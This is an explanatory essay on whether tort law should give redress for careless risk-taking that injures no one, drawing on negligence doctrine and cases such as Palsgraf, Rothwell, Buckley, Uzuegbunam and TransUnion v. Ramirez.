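# Tort law and wrongful risk that causes no injury

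## Two careless drivers, one injury: the problem and the terms it needs

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets one person sue another for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Careless injury produces more tort litigation than any other wrong. A careless person who injures somebody may owe them a great deal of money, while someone who is careless in the same way and puts people in the same danger, but injures nobody, usually owes nothing. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the second person has still wronged the people he endangered, and whether he owes them anything for it.

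In the standard illustration, two drivers take their eyes off the road for the same few seconds. One hits a pedestrian who steps out in front of him, while the other meets no one and drives on. Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, also stipulates that each driver could control whether he paid attention but not whether anyone was crossing.

Jeremy Waldron told a fuller version in 1995, quoted by Keating (2006) in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*. Two men named Fate and Fortune drive through a shopping district at or near the speed limit, and each turns his head to look at a shoe sale. Fortune looks back at the road and finishes his journey. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr. Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues Fate for $5 million, which is modest for such injuries but enough to bankrupt him, while Fortune owes nobody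 anything.

Fortune is probably the more typical driver. Keating cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study of "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., defined as those with no accident in the previous five years. They made, on average, at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. Not every error is negligent, but the figure suggests that most careless driving ends without injury, as Fortune's did.

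Criminal law also lets chance make a difference, though a smaller one. Zipursky observes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that a would-be murderer whose shot happens to miss has historically been punished less severely than one who kills. But he is still punished. Tort has no counterpart to the crime of attempt, so Fate faces ruin while Fortune owes nothing. The problem of outcome luck is whether chance should make so much difference.

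### The claim and its four elements

Torts include battery, deceit, defamation, trespass and negligence. Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care that was owed to them. Everyone holds the rights behind these torts against everyone else, whether or not they have an agreement. The person with the complaint, not the state, brings the case. English courts call her the claimant and American courts call her the plaintiff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains, she must prove that each element of the tort is more probable than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

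If she wins, the court usually orders the defendant to pay damages, a sum meant to compensate her for her losses. In a limited range of cases it may issue an injunction, an order to stop the wrongful activity. It may also award nominal damages, a token sum to recognize that a right was violated, or (rarely outside the United States) punitive damages on top of compensation. The great majority of cases settle before trial, and many people with a good claim never sue.

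A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, harm and a causal link between the breach and the harm (Adar and Perry, 2022, *Negligence Without Harm*). First, the defendant must have owed her a duty of care. A driver owes this duty to the people whom bad driving would foreseeably endanger, a limit that American lawyers associate with the case of *Palsgraf*.

He must then have breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Doing his best is no defence. In the leading case, a farmer who had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire honestly tried to reduce the danger but made it worse. The hayrick caught fire, the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages, and the court held him liable.

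The claimant must also have suffered actual damage, and the breach must have caused it. Courts test causation mainly by asking whether the damage would have happened but for the breach. They usually also ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen damage of that kind, which rules out liability for remote and freakish consequences.

A claim against Fortune satisfies the first two elements, at least as lawyers ordinarily describe them, because he owed care to the people around him and failed to take it. The claim fails under the harm requirement because he injured no one, and without damage there can be no causation either. Fortune did impose an unmaterialized risk on the other people in the street, meaning a danger that has not, or has not yet, produced the injury it threatened. His danger was over in seconds, while a worker who has breathed asbestos dust may live with the danger for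 decades before anyone knows whether it will cause illness.

### Harm, loss, injury and wrong

A good deal of confusion about Fortune comes from four words that lawyers do not use consistently.

A harm is a setback to a person's interests. If you beat someone at tennis, or win the affections of the person she loves, you may harm her without wronging her, because you had no duty to let her win. A wrong is the breach of a duty owed to a person. A stranger who walks across your field while you are away and leaves it as he found it wrongs you but, on most views, does you no harm.

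A loss is a cost that somebody bears, such as the wages the pedestrian misses while her leg mends. Losses can fall on people whom nobody has wronged. Suppose a careless contractor damages the only bridge to an island, and the shops there lose their customers. If the shopkeepers do not own the bridge, the contractor has violated no right of theirs, so they cannot recover the money they lost.

In everyday speech, "injury" means something like a broken leg. But according to *The Uninjured Plaintiff* (2020), the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, defines it as the invasion of any legally protected interest and reserves "harm" for loss or detriment in fact. By that definition, the stranger in the field has injured you. American Jurisprudence's *Damages § 2*, an entry in a legal encyclopedia, similarly distinguishes an injury, which is something done against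 a person's right, from the damage that results from it. According to the same entry, people sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

The meaning of "injury" matters because American judges often say that there is no tort without injury. If they mean that the claimant must be worse off, the maxim rules out a claim against Fortune. If they mean only that someone must have invaded her protected interests, we can't tell whether it rules out the claim until we know whether people have a protected interest in not being carelessly endangered. Judges generally mean the first. In the fraud case *Stromberger v. 3M Company*, Posner (1993) treated the maxim as a requirement that the fraud leave its victim worse off, and added, "The near miss is not actionable."

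In *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, Seth Lazar defends the distinction between harm and wrong on philosophical grounds. On his account, an injury is the violation of a right, and it involves both a harm and a wrong, neither of which reduces to the other. Either can be repaired without the other, the harm through compensation and the wrong through an apology.

Lazar also holds that every violation of a right does some harm, because a person has a right only where some interest of hers is weighty enough to put others under a duty. The stranger in the field has therefore either damaged your interest in exclusive control of your land or violated no right. If Lazar is right, Fortune likewise either set back some interest of the people he endangered, perhaps an interest in security, or violated none of their rights. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks trespass is a clear case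 of a wrong without a harm.

### The duty to take care and the duty to repair

Tort theorists separate two kinds of duty. Primary duties are duties not to wrong people, such as a driver's duty towards pedestrians. Secondary duties are duties of repair, which arise when someone has broken a primary duty. For example, a driver who breaks his duty and hits a pedestrian must pay for her treatment.

The legal philosopher John Gardner used a lunch appointment to explain the connection. If you promise to meet a friend at noon and are running late, you can no longer do what you promised, but your reasons for doing it remain. They are now reasons to do the next best thing, which is to turn up at 12:15. In the same way, Gardner thought, the reasons a driver had for not injuring the pedestrian become reasons to make good the injury.

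Under present law Fortune has no secondary duty to anyone. Whether he broke a primary duty depends on what exactly the duty requires. It might be a duty to drive carefully, which he broke when he turned his head, or a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, which he kept by luck.

Both versions appear in an early entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*. It first argues that if every motorist has a duty of reasonable care to those he might endanger, a reckless driver who hits nobody has still wronged them. A few paragraphs later it compares motoring with blasting. Someone who uses explosives has a duty not to injure people by blasting, however careful he is, while a motorist has a duty "not-to-harm-by-faultily-motoring", which he can meet by not harming anyone.

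The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about Fortune, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is only a supposition. The 2010 revision of *Theories of Tort Law* (2003) agrees with the second and states that the driver fails in his duty only when he injures someone negligently, recklessly or intentionally.

The four elements do not settle which version is right. They list breach separately from harm, which suggests that a driver can complete the breach before anyone is hurt. But a lawyer who prefers the second version can reply that "breach" here just means careless conduct, and that the tort, and therefore the wrong to the claimant, exists only when all four elements are present.

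Posner's comparison of tort with contract supports the same conclusion. A party to a contract can recover nominal damages for a breach that caused him no loss, because the breach itself is the wrong. Posner thought that a breach of duty in tort is not a wrong in itself. This is true of negligence but not of all torts, since trespass is actionable per se, meaning that the claimant need not prove any loss. It also leaves open whether the law of negligence should be this way.

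### Four answers about the driver who hits nobody

There are four positions one might take on Fortune and the people he endangered.

1. He did them no wrong. He drove badly, and the state may fine him for it, but the duty he owed to each person in the street was a duty not to injure them, and he did not.
2. He wronged them, but they have no claim to redress. Tort responds to wrongs that have injured someone, and his did not.
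3. He wronged them, and they ought to have some redress, even though he did them no harm.
4. He harmed them. To be exposed to a serious risk is already to be worse off, whatever happens next.

Someone who gives the first answer can still criticise Fortune's driving as severely as anyone else, because a person can act wrongfully without wronging anyone in particular. They deny only that the people in the street have a complaint of their own. Judges often don't distinguish this answer from the second. Easterbrook (1997), in *Janmark, Inc. v. Reidy*, wrote that "speeding is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured", and did not say whom, if anyone, the speeding driver wrongs. He didn't need to, because the case was about which state's courts could hear a dispute between two sellers of miniature shopping carts.

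The second answer leaves the law as it is, but accepts that people in the street have been wronged and that the courts will do nothing for them. Anyone who gives this answer therefore needs a reason why redress should require an injury.

Adar and Perry give the third answer. They argue that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk morally wrongs that person whether or not harm results, and they would abolish the harm requirement. On their view, there may be nothing to compensate, so redress could instead be an order to stop or a payment on some other basis.

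The fourth answer keeps the harm requirement but counts the risk itself as a harm. The claimant therefore meets the requirement as soon as the defendant exposes her to the danger, even if she never learns of it. This goes further than the undisputed claim that exposure to a risk can cause some other harm, such as anxiety or the cost of medical tests. Adar and Perry reject the fourth answer because they think it blurs the difference between a risk and a harm.

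Economic accounts of tort, including the one Posner developed as a scholar, treat liability as a way to get people to take precautions that cost less than the injuries they can be expected to prevent. An economist could therefore favour charging Fortune or leaving him alone without deciding whether he had wronged anyone, which is the question the four answers address.

The choice between them may not matter much for ordinary driving. The law can wait to see whether anyone is hurt. If nobody is, nobody pays, and if someone is, that person sues. But this works only if the accident leaves a claimant, a court and a defendant who can pay, and even Fate could not pay $5 million without going bankrupt. Developers of an AI system that might cause a catastrophe could do irreparable harm that leaves no claimant and no court. Courts do sometimes act before any harm has occurred, but the Stanford Encyclopedia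 of Philosophy notes that they typically do so to prevent harm that is virtually certain, and a catastrophe can be worth fearing even when it is far less likely. The people in danger would then need a claim before any injury occurred, and the first two answers do not give them one.

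## The rule that negligence without injury is not a tort

To explain why a driver like Fortune owes nothing, lawyers often cite a line from Frederick Pollock's English treatise on torts: "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." The line is famous because Benjamin Cardozo quoted it in the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co.* (1928). But Helen Palsgraf had been hurt, so her case was not a near miss, and she lost for a different reason.

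### Palsgraf

Palsgraf had bought a ticket to Rockaway Beach and was standing on the platform when two men ran for a train that was already moving. One got on without trouble, but the other, who was carrying a package, jumped aboard and looked as if he might fall. A guard on the train reached out to help him in, and a guard on the platform pushed him from behind. The package, about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, fell onto the rails. Nobody could have told by looking that it held fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked down some scales at the other end of the platform, which struck Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and won before a jury and on the first appeal, but the Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three.

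Cardozo, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that the guards had been careless towards the man with the package. But they had endangered his parcel at most, and nothing about it indicated danger to a woman standing many feet away. Palsgraf had to show "a wrong" to herself, a violation of her own right, rather than a wrong to somebody else. Cardozo reasoned that if someone jostles a neighbour in a crowd who turns out to be carrying a bomb, the man who brought the bomb is the one who has wronged the people at the edge of the crowd. When the New York Court of Appeals refused to rehear the case, it added that the result would be the same even if Palsgraf had been standing closer than the majority thought.

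One argument on Palsgraf's side was that someone who speeds through a crowded street does wrong whatever the consequences, so wrongfulness cannot depend on who gets hurt. Cardozo replied that such driving is wrongful in relation to other travellers only because an attentive person would see the danger to them, and that the same driving would not be wrongful on a racecourse.

This passage comes close to implying that Fortune wronged the people in the street, since the danger to them was plain. But Cardozo also described the right at stake as one against certain kinds of interference with bodily security, and Fortune did not interfere with anyone's body. Cardozo did not have to choose between these views, because Palsgraf had been injured.

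William Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. A reckless driver on Broadway is negligent, he wrote, "whether we strike an approaching car or miss it by an inch". He called this a wrong to the public, including people who might have been in the way but were not. Anyone injured by the careless act could sue, subject to proximate cause, the rule that courts do not trace consequences beyond a certain point. Andrews acknowledged that courts choose that point for reasons of convenience and rough justice, and called the choice "practical politics".

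Even so, Andrews did not think the driver who misses by an inch must pay anyone. He wrote that the right to damages also requires that the negligence injure the claimant's rights. A builder who lays a dam's foundations carelessly is liable only if the dam breaks because of them and floods property downstream.

"Negligence in the air" can mean carelessness that breached no duty to the claimant, or carelessness that did not injure her. Palsgraf was owed no duty, although she was injured, while the people Fortune endangered were owed a duty but were not injured. An argument for one requirement does not necessarily support the other. Andrews dropped the requirement of a duty to the claimant but kept the requirement of injury, and Adar and Perry would do the reverse. Under their proposal, a stranger outside the zone of foreseeable danger still could not sue, but someone inside it could sue without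 being injured.

Others think the requirements belong together. In *Does Tort Law Have a Future?*, Weinrib (2000) described liability for negligence as running from the creation of an unreasonable risk to the injury that occurs when that same risk materializes. Ramakrishnan (2026) thinks Cardozo misunderstood what torts are, but reports in *What Is a Tort?* that courts in most American states follow Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf* on the duty requirement.

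### How injury became part of the tort

The harm requirement is much older than *Palsgraf*. Medieval English law had no general liability for carelessness. According to Cardozo, a person hurt by another's direct aggression could sue in trespass, and liability for less direct damage grew up later through an offshoot called trespass on the case. Adar and Perry trace a separate tort of negligence to English law reports of the early nineteenth century. The reported cases follow a pattern in which the defendant did something carelessly and harm to the claimant followed.

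In 1903 the US Supreme Court stated the rule as "Causing harm by negligence is a tort", relying on the same treatise by Pollock that Cardozo later quoted. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, greatly widened the duty of care to cover anyone a person could reasonably foresee injuring, but a claim still required damage. Adar and Perry note that harm is also a key element of fault-based liability in civil law countries such as France and Germany, so the rule is not just a leftover from English procedure.

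The requirement also determines when a claim arises, and therefore when it expires. In *Cartledge v. Jopling* (1963), steel dressers who had inhaled dust at work developed the lung disease pneumoconiosis. Their claims were too late because, as the lawyer Nelson-Jones explains, the wrong was complete once it had caused a real injury, so time had started to run before they knew they were ill. Parliament has since changed the time limits, but the case shows that an injury can count as damage before the claimant notices it.

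Modern courts state the rule with few qualifications. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023), the New Hampshire Supreme Court said that the possibility of injury is enough to make an act negligent, but not to give anyone a cause of action. Adar and Perry also cite *Fogel v. Zell* (2000), in which a federal appeals court rejected the idea that a pedestrian has a contingent claim against every driver who might hit him.

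### Claims for the danger itself

Few people would bother to sue over a moment's danger on the road. Smokers and asbestos workers have brought harder cases.

Patricia Lowe had smoked a pack a day for five years, according to the Civics Learning Project's *Case Study Lowe v Philip Morris USA* (2018). In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Lowe v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2008), she alleged that the tobacco companies' negligence had significantly raised her risk of lung cancer and that she needed regular screening. She did not claim to be ill. She asked the court to order a programme of medical monitoring and help with quitting, for herself and other smokers.

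The court rejected the claim unanimously. As Adar and Perry report, it held that a threat of future physical harm does not support a claim in negligence. Lowe could not rely on the cost of screening either, because it was a purely financial loss. Negligence law does not usually protect people against such losses, as in the case of the shopkeepers on the island with the damaged bridge.

*Rothwell v. Chemical & Insulating Co.* (2007) tested the rule on claimants who had breathed asbestos at work and developed pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the membrane that covers the lungs. Plaques normally cause no symptoms, and doctors rarely detect them in the first twenty years after exposure, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' note on the case under its other name, *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*. But plaques do show that there is asbestos in the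 lungs. Holland, the trial judge, recorded that people with plaques had been getting damages from former employers, in court or by settlement, since about 1985.

The House of Lords ended the practice. The plaques did not shorten anyone's life or make other asbestos diseases more likely, so the claimants were no worse off for having them. Lord Hope accepted that a plaque could be called an injury or a disease, but held that it was not a harmful one. The claimants had also argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and their anxiety about it should count together. In *Johnston v NEI*, the legal scholar Stevens (2007) summarized the court's answer, which was that adding up several things that are not actionable does not produce something that is. The result did not surprise him, but he was dismayed that nobody had pressed a claim in contract, where an employee has to prove only the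 breach.

After *Rothwell*, the Scottish Parliament passed an Act in 2009 that made pleural plaques actionable in Scotland, and insurers failed to overturn it. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court allowed claims by workers who had become sensitized to platinum salts. They had no symptoms either, but they could no longer work near the salts without risking an allergic reaction. The 2018 decision is consistent with *Rothwell* if the test is whether a bodily change leaves someone worse off in some practical way. Being in danger would not meet that test, because it is not a bodily change.

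In *Atlantic Lottery Corp. v. Babstock* (2020), the claimants tried to avoid the need to prove damage by seeking disgorgement, a remedy measured by the defendant's gain. Gamblers in Newfoundland and Labrador sued the public corporation behind the province's video lottery terminals, alleging that the machines were deceptive and addictive and that the corporation had failed to warn players. To keep the case manageable as a class action, they did not try to prove what any individual had lost and asked instead for the corporation's profits.

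The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the negligence claim. Justice Brown, for a majority of five, reasoned that disgorgement is a remedy for a wrong, and negligence is not a complete wrong until it causes damage. In his view, people have a right not to suffer damage from unreasonable risks, but no right to be free of the risks themselves. The four dissenting judges would have let a claim for breach of contract proceed, but not the claim in negligence.

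Brown's reasoning is broader than a ruling on who gets the profits would require. It supports the first of the four answers about Fortune, that he wronged nobody in the street. *Rothwell* is narrower, since a court can deny that plaques are damage without deciding whether an employer who fills a workshop with asbestos dust wrongs his workers before they fall ill.

### Fear of illness

A claimant who cannot sue for a risk may be able to sue for effects the risk has already had on her, most commonly fear and the cost of medical tests.

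American states differ on when a person can recover for fear caused by negligence. According to Adar and Perry, the strictest states require a physical injury as well as distress, while more states allow a claim by anyone the negligence put in physical danger. The most generous require only that the distress was foreseeable. Most states also require the distress to be serious or to cause physical symptoms.

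Under the middle rule, a pedestrian who jumps clear of Fortune's car and suffers a lasting nervous illness may well have a claim. Someone who was just as close but had her back turned has no claim, even though she ran the same risk, because the law in these cases compensates fright.

In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this extends to dangers that take years to cause harm. Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, had worked around asbestos for about an hour a day for three years, often covered in insulation dust. One of his experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%, and another put it at 1% to 3%, but check-ups had found no sign of disease. His employer admitted negligence. Buckley sued for his distress and the cost of future check-ups under a federal statute that lets railway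 workers recover for an "injury" caused by negligence.

The railway statute already allowed claims for distress by workers who had suffered a "physical impact" or stood in immediate danger of physical harm. Buckley argued that his contact with the dust was a physical impact. Justice Breyer, for the majority, held that contact with a substance that might cause disease many years later did not qualify. He distinguished the earlier cases, which involved events such as collisions, explosions and a train narrowly missing the claimant, where contact caused or might have caused immediate harm.

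Breyer's other reasons were practical. Courts would struggle to tell real distress from exaggerated distress, and the evidence of Buckley's own distress was mixed. Workers had complained to supervisors and investigators, but Buckley had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred, and had kept smoking against medical advice. Juries would also find it hard to judge whether someone's reaction to a rise in the chance of dying of cancer from, say, 23% to 28% was reasonable. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and paying everyone who was afraid might leave less money for those who later became ill.

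These are reasons for keeping a very large class of claims out of court, but they do not suggest that Buckley had nothing to complain of. Breyer wrote that Buckley "has suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer", which, taken at face value, is the second answer, a wrong without redress. But Breyer made the remark in passing, and the court was interpreting a statute, so we can't rely on it much as a theory of tort.

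State courts nevertheless followed the decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Norfolk v Ayers amicus invitation*, a brief in a later railway case, lists rulings from Georgia and Texas that relied on *Buckley* to refuse damages for fear of asbestos disease. In that later case, decided in 2003, the Supreme Court allowed workers who already had asbestosis to recover for their fear of cancer if the fear was "genuine and serious", a limit that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has stressed in a brief. A person with a mild illness can thus recover damages for fear of a much worse one. California lets people who are not yet ill recover for fear of cancer, but in an ordinary negligence case they must show that they will more likely than not develop it. Buckley, whose risk was 5% or less, would have fallen far short of that.

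Mr Grieves, one of the claimants in the English case *Rothwell*, developed a psychiatric illness from his fear of asbestos disease. Psychiatric illness, unlike ordinary worry, counts as damage, but he still lost. According to Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim*, a solicitors' bulletin, the judges held that the risk would not have made a person of reasonable fortitude ill, so his employer could not have foreseen his illness.

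### The cost of medical tests

Claims for medical tests are more promising because a bill is easier to verify than a state of mind. Murphy describes an Illinois case in which parents sought the cost of screening their children for lead poisoning. The trial judge treated this as a claim for an increased risk of future harm and dismissed it. On appeal, the parents argued that they sought only the cost of the tests that the risk had made necessary, not compensation for the risk itself, and the appellate court accepted the distinction.

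West Virginia has gone further and allows monitoring claims as a separate kind of action. Its Supreme Court of Appeals does not require the claimant to have symptoms, but she must prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct significantly exposed her, compared with the general population, to a proven hazardous substance. The exposure must have raised her risk of a serious latent disease and made it reasonably necessary for her to have tests that she would not otherwise need. A test must also exist that can detect the disease early.

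Buckley's monitoring claim was for $950 a year for 36 years, or about $34,000. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this with the average of about $12,500 that a group of asbestos manufacturers had paid to settle claims by people already injured. Breyer acknowledged that the top courts of New Jersey, Utah and California had allowed monitoring claims by people without symptoms. But those courts had favoured safeguards, such as a court-supervised fund that pays for tests as they fall due. Buckley wanted a lump sum, whether or not an insurer or employer would have paid for the tests anyway. The majority refused that but left open whether a narrower remedy might be acceptable. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, would have allowed the claim.

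Many state courts reject even the narrower version. In 2007 the Mississippi Supreme Court turned down workers exposed to beryllium, and in 2013 the New York Court of Appeals turned down smokers who wanted scans for lung cancer. In Delaware, a federal judge dismissed a class action, ruling that "fearing an increased risk of disease" is not a legal injury there, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023. The claimants in *Brown*, also decided in 2023, had been exposed to PFOA, an industrial chemical. Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023) reports that the New Hampshire court would not treat the cost of tests as an injury when it arose only from an increased risk.

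The disagreement may change, because the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has drafted a rule that would allow people to recover monitoring costs without present bodily harm. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, object that this departs from tort law's traditional treatment of injury as essential to liability. They have a point, although the money would cover an expense the claimant actually faces.

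Monitoring awards depend on the cost of testing rather than the size of the risk, which weakens the objection. A person with a small added risk who needs an expensive yearly scan recovers more than a person with a large risk who needs a cheap blood test, and someone whose disease no test can catch early recovers nothing. Some places, including Maryland, let the owner of a dangerously defective product recover the cost of repairing it before it hurts anyone, and that award also depends on the cost of the repair rather than the size of the risk. Courts have come closest to pricing the risk itself in medical cases about a patient's lost chance of recovery, but even there they usually describe the lost chance as a harm.

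## Torts that need no loss, and what nominal damages are for

Walking across a stranger's field without permission is a tort even if it does no damage, while driving carelessly and narrowly missing someone is not. A theory of negligence has to explain both results, so it can't hold that every tort requires a loss.

### Violating a right without doing damage

The rule about the field is old. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English case about the king's messengers searching a writer's house, the court held that anyone who sets foot on another person's ground without permission is liable "though the damage be nothing", as reported in *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)*. Several other torts traditionally require no damage either.

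| Tort | What the defendant does | What the claimant has a right to |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Enters her land without permission | Control over who comes onto it |
| Battery | Intentionally touches her without consent or lawful excuse | Control over who touches her body |
| False imprisonment | Confines her without lawful authority | Freedom to leave |
| Assault | Intentionally makes her expect an immediate attack or other unlawful contact | Freedom from that expectation |
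| Libel | Publishes a defamatory statement about her in a lasting form | Her reputation |

Libel fits the pattern less well than the other torts because harm still matters. Courts have traditionally excused the claimant from proving loss because they presume that a libel damages her reputation in ways that are hard to measure. England tightened the rule in 2013, and a claimant there must now show serious harm to her reputation.

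Battery is a clearer case. Suppose a doctor strokes the hair of a patient who is asleep under anaesthetic. She feels nothing, recovers normally and never finds out. The doctor has still committed a battery, because she did not agree to the touching and it was not part of her treatment. He could not defend himself by proving that she was no worse off.

According to *Private Wrongs* (Kornhauser 2016), a review of the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's book, Ripstein distinguishes the wrong of using another person's body or property from the wrong of damaging it. He uses this distinction to explain how these cases differ from careless driving.

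### Ashby's vote

The best-known argument for allowing claims without loss comes from an election dispute. Matthew Ashby tried to vote in Aylesbury, and the constable, William White, refused his vote, according to British History Online's *The first parliament of Queen Anne*. Ashby sued White, and in 1703 all the judges of the King's Bench except Chief Justice Holt rejected the claim. Powell, one of the judges who rejected it, objected that Ashby had suffered no hurt or damage.

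The case summary *Ashby v White* quotes Holt's answer that every injury, by which he meant the violation of a right, "imports a damage" even if it does not cost the victim a farthing. He thought a right without a remedy was no right at all. *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)* shows that he also thought it irrelevant whether Ashby's candidate had won, because White had kept Ashby from voting either way.

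The House of Lords reversed the decision, and later courts in England and America treated Holt's view as settled law. His view replaced an older rule, stated in a 1625 case, that every action needed both an injury and damage. But the reversal may have had little to do with Holt's reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in 2021 that Ashby had tried to vote for a Whig, that the refusal was part of a Tory scheme to rig the election, and that the Lords were probably taking sides. The Lords also allowed Ashby the damages a jury had assessed, which may suggest they did not think the violation was enough by itself to support the action.

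Holt's phrase can mean that every violation of a right really does some harm, which is close to Lazar's view, or that courts should pretend it does harm so that the victim can sue. The practical result is the same.

Ashby had brought an action on the case, the form of claim from which negligence later developed. Powell argued that such an action required damage, but Holt's reply implies that the form of action did not itself require it.

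It does not follow from Holt's principle that the people Fortune endangered could sue. Holt began with a right that Ashby already had and argued that the law must protect it. The people in the street would first need to establish a right not to be carelessly endangered, as opposed to a right not to be carelessly injured, and Holt's principle cannot establish that right.

### What a dollar does

A jury awarded Ashby money, but a person who has lost nothing usually receives only nominal damages. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether nominal damages count as a remedy.

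Chike Uzuegbunam, a student at a public college in Georgia, was handing out religious literature and talking to other students about his faith when a campus police officer stopped him. College policy allowed these activities only with a permit and only in two speech areas, which made up 0.0015% of the campus. Uzuegbunam got a permit, but twenty minutes after he began to speak, another officer told him to stop because people had complained. He and another student sued. The college then dropped its policies, which left nothing for an injunction to forbid. Because the students had never asked for compensation, only their request for nominal damages remained.

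Eight of the nine justices held that Uzuegbunam's request for nominal damages was enough to let the case continue. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, described nominal damages as the default award when a claimant proves that someone has violated her right, unless she also proves that she is entitled to something more. Without nominal damages, people could sue over the loss of a few dollars but often not over the loss of a vote.

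Thomas also described a more practical use for nominal damages. If a neighbour diverts your stream for long enough and you do nothing, he may acquire a legal right to continue. A Maine court in 1832 gave the period as twenty years. Courts would not rule on boundaries in the abstract, but an owner could get a ruling by suing for nominal damages.

This explains part of the law of harmless trespass, since a crossing that does no damage today may cause the owner to lose some of her rights later. But it can't explain the case of the patient, because a doctor doesn't acquire a right to stroke people's hair by doing it unchallenged for twenty years, just as Fortune wouldn't acquire a right to drive without looking.

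Roberts, the only dissenter, thought that a dollar in nominal damages redresses nothing, because it neither compensates for a past loss nor prevents a future one. In his view, the claimant gains only a ruling that she was right about the law. He feared that anyone could now get free legal advice from a federal court by asking for a dollar. He also argued that courts historically gave nominal damages mostly to people who had tried and failed to prove a real loss, so that they could recover their legal costs.

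Thomas replied that Uzuegbunam could clearly have sued over a dollar in wasted bus fare, and that a partial remedy is still a remedy. This answers the complaint that the sum is too small, but it is less convincing against Roberts's main point, because a nominal dollar, unlike a refund of bus fare, would not replace anything Uzuegbunam had lost.

A better answer is that a remedy can do more than repair a loss. Uzuegbunam complained that officials had silenced him when they had no right to, and a judgment in his favour would establish that. To limit the damage he thought the ruling would do, Roberts proposed letting a defendant end such a case by paying the dollar, without any decision on who was right. Uzuegbunam would then have received all the money he asked for, but not the judgment that was probably his reason for suing. The token sum has little value in itself, as the objection says,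 but it doesn't follow that the claimant gains nothing by winning.

If the ruling is what matters, a declaration that the defendant violated the claimant's rights would serve much the same purpose as a dollar in damages. Historically, nominal damages were partly a substitute for such a declaration. Awarding the dollar also establishes that the defendant owes the claimant something, however little, which matters mainly to people who think of tort as a matter between two parties.

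### A pound for unlawful detention

The same issue divided the UK Supreme Court (2011) in *Lumba*. The British government had detained foreign nationals who had finished their prison sentences and were awaiting deportation. According to the UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the government did so under a secret policy that was inconsistent with its published one. But it could lawfully have detained the men under the published policy, and would have done so.

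The court held by six votes to three that the government was liable for false imprisonment. The men would have been detained anyway, but this affected only the damages, which a different majority of six set at £1. Lord Hope, Lord Walker and Lady Hale disagreed with that amount.

*Lumba* is a less clear example of a wrong without a loss than the walk across the field. The men lost their freedom, which most people would call a serious harm. They had "no loss" only by comparison with what would have happened if the government had followed the law. Anyone who judges detention by the experience itself rather than by that comparison will find £1 insulting.

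An Irish judge, Hogan, took roughly this view in a 2022 case discussed in *Damages and the essence of false imprisonment*. Hogan thought that nominal awards in such cases would "seriously devalue" the tort, and that victims should normally receive a substantial sum to mark the importance of their liberty. Hogan objected that a token sum was too little for the right at stake, whereas Roberts thought it was too little to justify a lawsuit. Hogan's objection is a reason to award more, and it would apply with some force to a person carelessly exposed to a serious danger, if she had a right not to be exposed to it.

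### False credit files that nobody saw

Three months after *Uzuegbunam*, the US Supreme Court considered the claims of people whose rights a company had apparently violated, but who could show only a risk of harm.

TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names, so the alert flagged thousands of innocent people. In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell a car to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, because he was on what the salesman called a "terrorist list". Ramirez's wife bought the car instead.

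Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. Their main claim was that TransUnion had broken its duty under a federal statute to use reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, but not those of the other 6,332. The jury gave everyone in the class $7,337.30, of which $984.22 was statutory damages and the rest was punitive. The awards came to more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

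In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had been sent out could recover damages for the inaccurate files. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the majority took this to mean that a claimant must have suffered a concrete harm, even where Congress has given her a right to sue. The majority thought sending out a misleading report was similar enough to defamation to count as a concrete harm. It did not think the same of leaving a report in a database, which it compared to writing an insulting letter and keeping it in a desk drawer.

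The 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion had at least exposed them to the risk that it would send the reports later. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that a person can seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. But he held that risk alone can't support a claim for damages unless exposure to it caused some separate harm. He reasoned that a claimant can sue for the feared harm if it happens, and otherwise has no harm to sue for. He gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which he wrote would ordinarily be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit".

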